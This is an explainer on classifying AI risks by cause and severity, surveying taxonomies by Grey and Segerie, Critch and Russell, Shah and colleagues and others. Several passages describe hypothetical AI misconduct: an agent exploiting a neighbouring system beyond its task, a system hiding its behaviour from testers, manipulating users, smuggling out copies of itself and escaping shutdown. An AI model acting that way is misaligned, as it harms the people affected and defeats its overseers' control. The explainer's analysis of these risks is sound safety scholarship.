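# The spectrum of AI risks from dangerous capabilities to existential threats

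## What does it mean to put AI risks on one spectrum?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm on very different scales. A hiring program may turn down a qualified applicant because of bias in its training data, while some researchers fear that advanced systems could cause human extinction. A spectrum of AI risk is an attempt to place all these outcomes, and the abilities that might lead to them, on one scale. Researchers use such scales to compare dangers, developers to decide when a new model needs stronger safeguards, and legislators to decide which models to regulate. Most of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can write, program and do many other tasks, often for purposes their developers did not foresee.

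*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of the field, is subtitled "From Dangerous Capabilities to Existential Threats". That scale runs from dangerous capabilities, which are things a model can do, to existential threats, which are things that could happen to humanity. These are different kinds of thing, and separating them takes some vocabulary from safety engineering.

### Capability, hazard, risk and harm

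The high voltage in a live electric cable behind a plaster wall is a hazard, a condition that can injure someone. If a builder drills into the cable and burns his hand, the drilling is the event and the burn is the harm. The risk combines how likely such an injury is with how bad it would be. The owner can lower the risk without reducing the voltage, by marking where the cable runs or fitting a switch that cuts the current.

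The terms "hazard" and "risk" come from international standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that an AI system is safe, gives the usual safety-engineering definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The paper also notes that AI researchers' "threat model", a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, closely resembles the engineers' "hazardous event". Business standards define risk more loosely. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the general standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as dangers. They prefer the safety definition for advanced AI because the aim there is to protect people.

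Ziosi and colleagues also explain the wider term "risk source", which means anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. Hazards are one class of risk source. Others, such as poor data or confusion over who makes a decision, are not harmful in themselves. For AI, the sources include a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do, such as stating falsehoods) and its affordances (what its surroundings, such as the tools and accounts it can reach, allow it to do). Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' safety frameworks focus on capabilities and propensities, and cover affordances and the setting in which people use the model less systematically.

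A capability is a source of risk, not a risk in itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk arises from the combination of what a model can do, how hostile people behave and how weak real systems are. It describes models of cybercrime that trace AI's effect through four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage done.

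Suppose that 20 criminal groups each attempt five break-ins a year, that one attempt in ten succeeds, and that each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is 20 × 5 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. A new AI model doubles the success rate, which raises the expected loss to $20 million. Defenders then use the same model to repair their systems, and the success rate falls back to one in ten, which returns the expected loss to $10 million. A test of whether the model can find weaknesses would have given the same result before and after the repairs, because the model's capability did not change. This is why Jackson and colleagues deny that capability tests measure risk directly.

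Writers on AI use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" inconsistently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) says the literature often treats them as interchangeable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, define a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, which does not separate a live cable from the act of drilling into it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes capabilities as hazards because they are dual-use, meaning that they serve both good and bad ends, but notes that the line between a hazard and other risk sources is partly subjective. Capabilities differ from a live cable, which burns whoever touches it, because a model's skill at finding software flaws hurts nobody until a person or a system uses it.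 "Source of risk" is therefore a safer description of a capability than "hazard".

### Cause and severity

Grey and Segerie work at the French Center for AI Safety. In their survey, a chapter of the textbook *AI Safety Atlas*, they sort risks along two dimensions.

One dimension in this framework is cause, meaning who or what bears the main responsibility. Misuse covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, for example by writing malicious software or designing a biological weapon. Misalignment covers AI systems that pursue outcomes their developers and users did not intend. Systemic risks, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power, come from the way AI spreads through markets, institutions and daily life, with responsibility spread across so many people that no one in particular is at fault. The framework sorts risks by cause to show where someone could step in. Screening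 customers may stop a criminal, but it does nothing about a model that has learned the wrong goal. Other frameworks divide the causes differently.

The other dimension is severity. Individual and local harms stay within a limited group, as when a self-driving car crashes or a lending program treats some applicants unfairly. Catastrophic harms affect about a tenth of the world's population, though sources differ on the figure, and humanity can eventually recover from them. Existential harms end in extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Grey and Segerie treat existential harms separately because they would leave no one able to learn from the mistake and correct it.

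Dangerous capabilities contribute to all three causes. Deception, the first on Grey and Segerie's list, is an example. A scammer can use a model that deceives well, a misaligned system could hide its behaviour from its testers, and large amounts of convincing false material could weaken the public's ability to tell what is true. The rest of the list is situational awareness (a model's grasp of what it is and of its circumstances, including whether someone is testing it), power seeking, autonomous replication (copying itself to new computers and keeping the copies running) and agency. Not all of these are strictly capabilities. Grey and Segerie describe power seeking as a tendency, which makes it a propensity in Ziosi and colleagues' terms. The difference matters when designing tests, because a model may be able to do something but rarely do it.

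A chart early in the survey shows risk rising with capability, through catastrophe to existential threat. Its caption describes the curves as illustrative and not tied to any particular forecast. Nobody fitted them to data, and it is hard to see how anyone could have, since the vertical axis would need a measure of risk, which capability alone does not provide. In the cybercrime example, the same level of capability went with two different levels of risk.

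Grey and Segerie make a historical argument consistent with the chart. They write that a person with a rock might harm five people, a person with a bomb a hundred, and a person with a nuclear weapon in 1945 a quarter of a million. A nuclear winter today could harm almost 5 billion. If AI becomes more powerful than every earlier tool, a single person misusing it might harm everyone. The argument has some force as an account of the worst that could happen, but it is much weaker evidence of what is likely. Nuclear arsenals, and the harm they could do, grew enormously after 1945, yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since, because of governments and luck rather than the weapons' power. The chart therefore shows, at most, that greater capability increases the maximum possible harm.

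### One ability, several outcomes

An AI model that is good at finding software flaws, mistakes that let an outsider do something the program's owner never allowed, can make people safer. For example, a company can run the model over its own code, find a flaw and repair it before anyone can exploit it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, makes the general point that identifying a weakness helps defenders fix it just as much as it helps attackers exploit it.

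A criminal gang might use the same model to break into a clinic's records system and demand a ransom. This is misuse, because people intended the harm and the model did what they asked. The harm is local if the clinic restores its records within the week. The same kind of crime would rank much higher on the scale of severity if the gang exploited a flaw in software that runs the power grids of several countries, even if the attack were no harder for the model to carry out.

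Harm can also occur when nobody intends it. Suppose a firm asks an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions with little supervision, to check the security of one server. The agent cannot finish the job with the access it has, so it exploits a flaw in a neighbouring system that belongs to someone else. This is misalignment because neither the developer nor the user wanted the agent to do that. Stopping criminals from using AI would not have prevented it.

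A hospital might also let the model repair its software automatically. A faulty repair then stops the scheduling system, and surgeons postpone their operations. No attacker is involved, and the model pursues only the outcome the hospital wanted. None of Grey and Segerie's three causes covers this case. They treat accidents as a "risk amplifier", something that makes other risks more likely and more severe, alongside races between developers, corporate indifference, failures to cooperate and the unpredictability of progress. That seems wrong here, because the faulty repair caused the postponements by itself rather than amplifying another danger. Bengio and colleagues' category of malfunctions fits better.

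Finally, the tool may work so well that most hospitals, airlines and banks buy it from one supplier. Each purchase makes sense, but together they allow a single bad update to stop all the buyers at once. Something similar happened without AI in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights, forced hospitals to cancel surgery and stopped banks from processing transactions. Grey and Segerie put the cost at more than $5 billion. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that arise from changes in behaviour, organisations and social structures rather than directly from what AI can do. On that definition, the model's skill contributes only indirectly, by leading so many firms to buy it. The European Union's AI Act uses the term differently, for risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.

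None of these cases comes near an existential catastrophe, and skill at finding flaws does not lead to one by itself. In Grey and Segerie's account of how an AI system might permanently escape human control, the system would also have to earn money, acquire computers, install working copies of itself on them and adapt when people tried to shut it down. Finding flaws would help with some of this, but making ever larger ransom demands would not lead to permanent escape.

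### Three claims in one word

The claim that all these outcomes lie on a spectrum could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

In the most modest sense, putting AI risks on one spectrum means ranking their outcomes by severity. This is easy at the extremes, since extinction is worse than an unfair loan decision, but harder in the middle. Grey and Segerie reproduce a grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that separates how many people a harm reaches from how badly it hurts each of them. A leak of personal data that slightly annoys a billion people scores high on reach and low on depth, while a false accusation that ruins one life scores low on reach and high on depth. Ranking these two harms requires deciding how much weight to give reach and depth. Risk also depends on probability, which a ranking by severity leaves out.

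"Spectrum" can also mean that small and large harms have common causes. The software example partly supports this, because every case involved the same capability. The other causes differed from case to case: criminal intent, an agent's pursuit of its task, an error in a repair, and an industry's reliance on one supplier. Removing the capability would prevent all of these harms, but it would also prevent the useful repairs. Most other remedies would address only one or two of the cases.

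In the boldest sense, putting AI risks on one spectrum means that lesser harms turn into greater ones. Grey and Segerie lean towards this view when they promise to show how "existing trends could escalate to catastrophic outcomes". But incidents can grow more severe without one leading to the next. If a gang extorts a clinic this year and another gang, with a better model, blacks out a city next year, the first attack need not have brought about the second. Escalation requires a link between them. The ransom might pay for the second attack, or repeated losses might leave a hospital too weak to survive the next. Some theorists believe that many small harms could wear society down in this way until a shock breaks it. One recovery proves little, but the CrowdStrike failure does show that a harm can spread very widely and still stop. It spread across several industries within hours, then subsided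 as airlines, hospitals and banks went back to work.

Ranking AI risks by severity does not show that lesser harms develop into greater ones, though a scale can easily give that impression. Doctors can rank a bruise, a broken leg and a heart attack without supposing that bruises develop into heart attacks. A shared cause does not establish escalation either. Worn brakes lead to both dented bumpers and fatal collisions, but the dents do not lead to the collisions. Whether harms escalate matters for deciding which risks to work on. If lesser harms do turn into greater ones, work on today's fraud and outages also helps prevent catastrophe. Otherwise, the two may compete for the same money and attention, except where they share a cause that one remedy can address.

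Each claim therefore needs its own test. The ranking passes if people with different priorities can apply one definition of severity to the same case and agree on the result. The claim of common causes passes if the capabilities and pressures behind small incidents also appear in well-founded accounts of large ones. The claim of escalation needs an explanation of how one harm causes the next and why people would fail to recover in between.

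## How are misuse, accidents, misalignment and systemic risks told apart?

Researchers classify the causes of AI harms in different ways. Some ask who, if anyone, meant harm, some ask who is accountable for the technology, and some ask which safeguard would have helped. They use many of the same terms but draw the boundaries in different places, so whether small and large harms appear to have common causes depends on the classification.

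### Looking behind the last step

In the late 2010s, people working on AI policy mostly sorted its risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, either a person abusing the system or the system failing. Their example is an early 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

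Zwetsloot and Dafoe test whether a risk is structural by imagining that one person had behaved differently. A more cautious engineer might have left the brake on. But if another engineer with the same boss and competitors would have switched it off, the risk stays roughly the same and its cause is structural, meaning that it lies in the surrounding incentives. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

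AI can also change incentives. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track hidden missiles and submarines, a government might fear losing that ability and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. AI would have contributed to the resulting war even if nobody had misused an AI system and no AI system had malfunctioned or taken part in the fighting.

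Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective on risk alongside misuse and accidents, so the Uber crash can be an accident and also have a structural cause. Other writers have made "structural risk" a separate category. Almost any harm has some incentive behind it, so almost any harm could fit that category. Limiting it to risks in which structural causes are especially important would leave its boundaries vague, according to a footnote in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*.

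### Who made it, and what did they expect?

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort risks by accountability. They start from a society-wide harm and ask up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. If no unified group created it, the harm is type 1, diffusion of responsibility. An example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage.

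If a unified group did create the technology, the type of harm depends on what its members expected and intended. Harm is "bigger than expected" (type 2) if they foresaw no major effect on society, and "worse than expected" (type 3) if they foresaw a major effect but no substantial risk. If they anticipated harm but did not intend it, they showed willful indifference (type 4). Intended harm is criminal weaponization (type 5) or, if the creators were acting for a government, state weaponization (type 6).

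Every question has only two answers, so every large-scale harm falls into one of the categories. Critch and Russell borrowed this method from fault trees, diagrams that safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system could fail. They admit that completeness alone is of little use, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. A scheme is useful only if it helps people notice new risks or think of remedies.

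Their scheme divides accidents into two kinds. In one story, a company generates a large body of hate speech to train its filters, and the text leaks and people use it. In another, an email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous, and over several years it leaves a large part of the population distrustful. The first company needed to limit how far its work could spread. The second expected to reach over a billion people, and should have measured whether the product was good for them as well as how much they used it.

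Sorting harms by what people expected has a drawback, though, because an investigator has to find out what a company knew and when. In Critch and Russell's story of type 3, a mediation program learns to keep governments dependent on it, which its makers never wanted. In their story of type 4, a company's testing software learns a similar trick, employees complain, and the company carries on because the strategy is profitable. The software behaves in much the same way in both stories, and the type of harm depends on what the people around it knew.

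### Which safeguard would help?

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort risks by the kind of safeguard that would reduce them. Their paper sets out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match skilled people across a wide range of mental work. It has four groups:

- Misuse, in which a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes.
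- Misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes, in which the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks, which come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and which changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have prevented.

Developers can guard against misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. They can vet customers, watch for suspicious requests and protect the model from theft. To guard against misalignment, they can improve the oversight that shapes a model during training, then limit the finished system's access and monitor it closely, as they would with an employee they do not trust.

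Mistakes call for more ordinary engineering. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line by overloading it, because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Testing the agent, introducing it in stages, or having another program check its actions might prevent this. Making the agent more capable might also prevent it, which is a good reason to keep mistakes separate from the other groups, because greater capability makes a model more useful to a criminal and more dangerous if it has the wrong aims.

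The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what a system "knows", a word Shah and colleagues use very broadly. It covers a bias that a model has learned as a kind of instinct, and even cases where training has led the model to treat a harmful action as good. Applying the test therefore requires evidence about the model's inner workings, which an ordinary incident report may not contain. Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse also leaves out a government that builds an AI weapon for its own use, because the government is the developer and so is not acting against the developer's wishes. Critch and Russell's type 6 covers that case.

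Shah and colleagues then set aside two of their four groups. They leave out structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone. They leave out mistakes because standard safety practice has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. That may be too optimistic, since safety practice helps only if developers follow it. Grey and Segerie point out that aviation and nuclear engineering test extensively because their failures can be irreversible, whereas AI developers often keep the habits of consumer software, where a failure is usually an inconvenience.

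A simpler scheme ties the causes to stages in a model's development and use. Misalignment arises in training, misuse becomes possible at deployment, and systemic risks grow as businesses and governments hand more of their work to AI. The scheme shows that solving the problem at one stage doesn't solve the next. A perfectly aligned model can still obey a terrorist, and even if terrorists are denied access, it may put millions of people out of work. But the stages are a better guide to where a risk begins than to when it does harm. A flaw that enters in training may stay hidden until customers use the model. Misuse can also happen before deployment if someone steals the model.

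### Where do accidents belong?

Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and systems that escape human control. The table applies this scheme and the others to the four cases in which a model is good at finding software flaws. The entries follow from the definitions, since none of the researchers classified these cases. The entries for Critch and Russell are based on the assumption that each harm has grown to the scale of a society and that the developer did not foresee it.

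| Scheme | A gang uses the model to extort a clinic | An agent breaks into a neighbouring system to finish its job | A faulty automatic repair stops a hospital's scheduling | One supplier's bad update stops many industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Accident | Accident with a structural cause |
| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected; criminal weaponization if the gang built the model | Worse than expected | Worse than expected | Worse than expected |
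| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment if the agent knew this was against the developer's intent, otherwise a mistake | Mistake | Mistake in the update, structural risk in the dependence |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunction | Malfunction | Systemic risk |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse | Misalignment | None of the three causes | Systemic risk |
| Stages of a model's life | Deployment | Training | No clear place | Diffusion |

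Critch and Russell's scheme hardly separates the cases, because their questions are about the creators, and the creator could be the same well-meaning company in every case. The scheme therefore helps in deciding what to demand of a developer, but is much less useful to a clinic that wants to know what it is defending against.

The other schemes disagree about whether the agent and the faulty repair belong in the same category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition makes both of them accidents, and Bengio and colleagues' makes both of them malfunctions, so the two harms share a cause under either scheme. Shah and colleagues separate them by what the system knew. Anyone who claims that small and large harms have the same causes therefore has to say which scheme they are using. A crashing program and an AI system that resists shutdown may both count as malfunctions, but this is not evidence that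 the same repair would fix both.

Grey and Segerie differ most from the rest in how they treat accidents. They follow Shah and colleagues in defining an accident as harm that people or AI systems cause without realising the consequences, but they count accidents only as amplifiers of other risks. One of their examples supports this view. While OpenAI was training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, someone accidentally reversed a sign in the code that scored its answers. The model still wrote fluently but learned to be as offensive as possible, and the team, who were asleep, noticed only when training had finished. The accident caused misalignment, because a person's mistake produced a model that pursued an outcome nobody wanted.

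Their other examples fit less well. A failed seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and killed its crew of seven, and chemicals used in refrigerators damaged the ozone layer. These errors caused the damage directly, as the faulty hospital repair did. An error can evidently be a cause or an amplifier, so accidents belong in both categories.

Part of the dispute is about blame. In a discussion under the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader took its author to mean that much of the risk of existential catastrophe could come from negligence, which falls between accident and misuse because nobody intends the harm but someone should have prevented it. Rohin Shah, the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied that calling something an accident need not excuse anyone. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft accidents and still blame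 Boeing. He thought the word "structural" more strongly implies that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Critch and Russell avoid the argument by making a separate type for negligence in which the creators foresaw the danger.

### Competition and other amplifiers

The idea of an amplifier works better for competition. Suppose two developers each plan three months of safety tests. If one skips the tests, it reaches the market first and wins customers. If the other then skips them too, neither has an advantage, and both have released a less tested model than they wanted to. Both end up worse off, even though each made a sensible choice given what its rival might do.

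Grey and Segerie describe how such races worsen all three of their causes of risk. Developers who hurry may release a powerful model before they have secured it against criminals, which increases misuse. They also have less time to discover that a model has learned the wrong goal, which increases misalignment. And businesses may come to depend on AI before anyone has prepared for its failure. Trading firms, for instance, adopted fast algorithms to compete before exchanges had adequate ways to halt a runaway market, which contributed to flash crashes.

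In this account, competition amplifies the risks of a dangerous product but does no harm by itself. Competition between makers of crossword puzzles, for example, endangers nobody. Checking whether a factor is still dangerous when the product is harmless is a fair way to tell whether it causes risk or amplifies it. The distinction is also useful in practice, since a measure that slows a race could reduce several risks at once. Competition doesn't always lead to carelessness. Drug companies compete fiercely, but regulators require extensive tests before a drug is sold, and a company that cuts corners faces lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Grey and Segerie argue that AI developers face much weaker versions of these pressures.

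Indifference, another of their amplifiers, means knowing about a danger and going ahead anyway, as Ford did in the 1970s when it calculated that lawsuits over the Pinto's exploding fuel tank would cost less than a recall. Collective action problems arise when everyone would gain from a safety measure but each would rather leave it to others. Unpredictability leaves less time to prepare. In 2021, professional forecasters expected the best AI model to solve 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%.

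Other taxonomies treat these amplifiers as causes or risks. Indifference is Critch and Russell's type 4, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe would count competitive pressure as a structural cause. The disagreement matters little here because the remedies are similar. Grey and Segerie want regulation and legal liability that make carelessness expensive, and Critch and Russell want industry standards and continual checks on how products affect people.

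### Counting causes in the MIT repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tried to bring such schemes together in *The AI Risk Repository*. Their database, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects risks listed by other researchers and re-sorts them under common headings. The 2026 journal version covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The latest expansion added about 200 of these, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

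Slattery and colleagues ask three questions about the cause of each risk. The first is whether a decision or action by a human or by an AI system brings it about. They attribute 42% of the risks to AI and 38% to humans, and put 20% under "other", which covers interactions between the two and unclear cases. The second is whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal. They class 35% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and the intention was unclear in the source for the other 30%. The third is when the risk arises. They place 13% before deployment and 62% after it, while 25% span both periods or have no stated time.

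The most common combination, at 18% of the risks, is intentional harm by humans after deployment, the standard picture of misuse. Unintentional harm by AI after deployment, the standard picture of an accident, is second at 14%. The remaining two-thirds or so differ from both pictures in at least one respect, which supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint that dividing risks into misuse and accidents leaves out a great deal.

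These percentages show how often researchers wrote about each kind of risk, not how dangerous it is. If ten documents list biased hiring, it enters the database ten times, however common or serious it is. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not record how likely or severe each risk is. The share for the period before deployment may be small only because few people have studied it. Slattery and colleagues define deployment as starting when end users, not just developers, use the product, so harm a model causes while its developer is still testing it would fall into this earlier period.

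The definition of intention can also lead to conflicting classifications. If an agent breaks into a neighbouring system to finish its job and gets the result its plan predicted, a coder could call this intentional because the agent expected it, or unintentional because its users did not. Slattery and colleagues tell coders to follow the wording of the original document, which determines how the risk is coded but does not resolve whether the act was intentional.

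A second classification sorts the same risks by the kind of hazard or harm, in seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of consensus reality |
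| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
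| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

This taxonomy treats competition as a risk in its own right, whereas Grey and Segerie treat it as an amplifier. The 74 documents cover on average only eight of the 24 subdomains, so it is worth checking any single scheme against the full list. Subdomains are safer to cite by name than by number, because 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons in the paper but fraud in the online version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*.

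### Would two people sort the risks alike?

Three of the repository's authors sorted the risks, with one person coding each risk and consulting the team where it seemed necessary. Earlier, when choosing which documents to include, Slattery and colleagues ran a trial in which two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23. They report no agreement figure for the coding of the risks, and they say they have not tested whether independent users can reliably sort new risks into their categories.

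Coders can often agree by luck. If two coders assigned risks at random to AI, humans and "other" in the repository's proportions of 42%, 38% and 20%, they would agree on 0.42² + 0.38² + 0.20² of the entries, or about 36%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond luck by the maximum possible agreement beyond luck. If two coders agreed on 70% of the entries, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.53, roughly halfway from luck to perfect agreement. Without such a figure, readers can't tell whether the gap between 42% for AI and 38% for humans reflects the documents or the coders' habits.

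Some headings overlap, so people are likely to disagree about where a risk belongs. The subdomain "dangerous capabilities" covers systems whose abilities, including weapons development and hacking, increase their potential for mass harm. The subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons covers people who use AI to hack or develop weapons. A document that warns of a model helping terrorists make a weapon fits both, since one heading describes the ability and the other its use. Slattery and colleagues say their domains are not mutually exclusive, yet they file each risk only under the most relevant one. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which relies on these headings, 272 experts rated the two subdomains separately, although some may have pictured the same attack both times.

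If a single event can be classed as an accident, a malfunction or a case of misalignment, and no one has shown that two people would class it the same way, the label may depend more on the person classifying it than on the event. Shah and colleagues state that their four groups are neither exclusive nor exhaustive, and decline to call them a categorisation. They defend the groups as a guide to remedies, which can be useful even when a risk belongs to more than one group.

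These categories are useful where different labels lead to different actions. Misuse and misalignment mostly need different safeguards, although monitoring helps with both. For mistakes, a more capable model may be the solution. The categories are least useful for structural risks, which Shah and colleagues say often need a separate approach each time, so the label rules out simple remedies without identifying an alternative.

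If the purpose is to find remedies, however, there is little reason to put each risk in only one category. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself, and they would apply the safeguards for both misalignment and misuse. The Uber crash should also be put in more than one category, because a regulator who treats it only as an accident may order a better braking system without addressing the pressure that led the engineers to switch off the old one.

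## Where do serious, catastrophic and existential harm begin?

People define the levels of severity differently, even though severity looks easier to judge than cause. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of what might wipe out humanity, notes that global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition". Some documents set the threshold for a catastrophe at a few dozen deaths, and others at hundreds of millions. "Existential" has a more settled meaning, which comes mainly from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord.

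### Bostrom's grid

The grid that Grey and Segerie reproduce developed from a simpler one in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which had two dimensions called scope (how many people a risk affects) and intensity (how badly it affects them).

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

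A harm is endurable if its victims can recover or find ways to cope. It is terminal if it kills them or severely and permanently reduces their chance of the life they hope for. A life sentence in prison, for example, is terminal for one person. An existential risk is global and terminal. In Bostrom's words, the outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

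This puts some appalling events in the endurable column. Bostrom's examples include a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. He calls them extremely horrible and says they could be terminal for many of their victims, but that humanity could eventually recover. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that he sets the bar unnecessarily high and puts planetary-scale historical violence in a lesser category. The word "endurable" does invite that complaint, but the grid sorts global harms by whether humanity as a whole could recover, and a world war and extinction differ in that respect.

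Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) uses a grid with more levels. Severity can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing (causing death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life). Scope can be personal, local, global, trans-generational (affecting many generations) or pan-generational (affecting all or almost all future generations). Existential risks are both crushing and pan-generational. In a 2008 version, which Torres (2015) discusses in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, "transgenerational" instead meant all the generations that could ever exist.

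The extra levels account for how long a harm lasts. A tyranny that ruled the whole world for 500 years and then fell would be in the same box as the thinning ozone layer in the 2002 grid, because humanity would eventually recover. In the 2013 grid, it would be crushing and trans-generational, one step short of existential.

### What permanence changes

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and it excludes new dark ages, however terrible, because people might one day emerge from them. Ord describes three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible state. In a passage that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes,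 Ord extends "humanity" to include any new moral agents that humans might create.

Permanence matters because societies usually learn to manage danger by trial and error. After an air crash, investigators study the wreckage and find the fault, and airlines repair it in other aircraft. Bostrom argued in 2002 that this method fails for existential risks, since a single error would leave no chance to learn. He counts the first atomic explosion as the first human-made existential risk, because some people then feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but the only safe way to find out was to work it out before exploding a bomb.

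Only extinction leaves nobody to learn from what happened. Survivors of a permanent collapse might understand what went wrong but lack the means to rebuild, and people in a permanent dystopia might understand it but be unable to remove their rulers.

Harm below the existential level can also be irreversible. Death is irreversible for the person who dies, and genocide can be irreversible for a people. But others survive those events and can build safeguards against the next one, which is the best reason to treat existential catastrophe as different in kind from a very large disaster.

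However, permanence is harder to observe than a death toll, because calling a collapse permanent means forecasting centuries ahead. In the fifth year of Bostrom's imagined empire, nobody could have known whether it would last ten years or a thousand. Even experts' forecasts are contestable. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely, which would leave extinction and dystopia as the main concerns.

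The definition also depends on a view of what humanity's potential is. Bostrom lists four classes of existential risk in his 2013 paper:

- Human extinction before technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that any civilisation could achieve.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches that maturity.
- Flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches it in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
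- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them for good.

A world of contented farmers who never advanced further would count as permanent stagnation, but many people would not call it a catastrophe, let alone one comparable to extinction. Bostrom even suggests that permanently ruling out changes to human biology might be an existential catastrophe, although others may see such a rule as a safeguard.

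Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to compare extinction with a disaster that kills almost everyone. Parfit considered three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years. He thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war.

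Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for a billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, it could support 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about 100 years each. That is more than a million times the number of people alive now. By this estimate, reducing the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth 100 million (10⁸) lives.

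The calculation assumes that the value of lives can be added up, and that each life counts equally no matter when it is lived or whether the person exists yet. Anyone who thinks we owe much less to people who may never be born can reject the result and still consider extinction the worst outcome, though not by a factor of a million. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, argues that scholars should openly acknowledge such moral assumptions. Bostrom states his, but others can easily quote his figure of 10¹⁶ lives without them.

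### Where laws, companies and researchers draw the line

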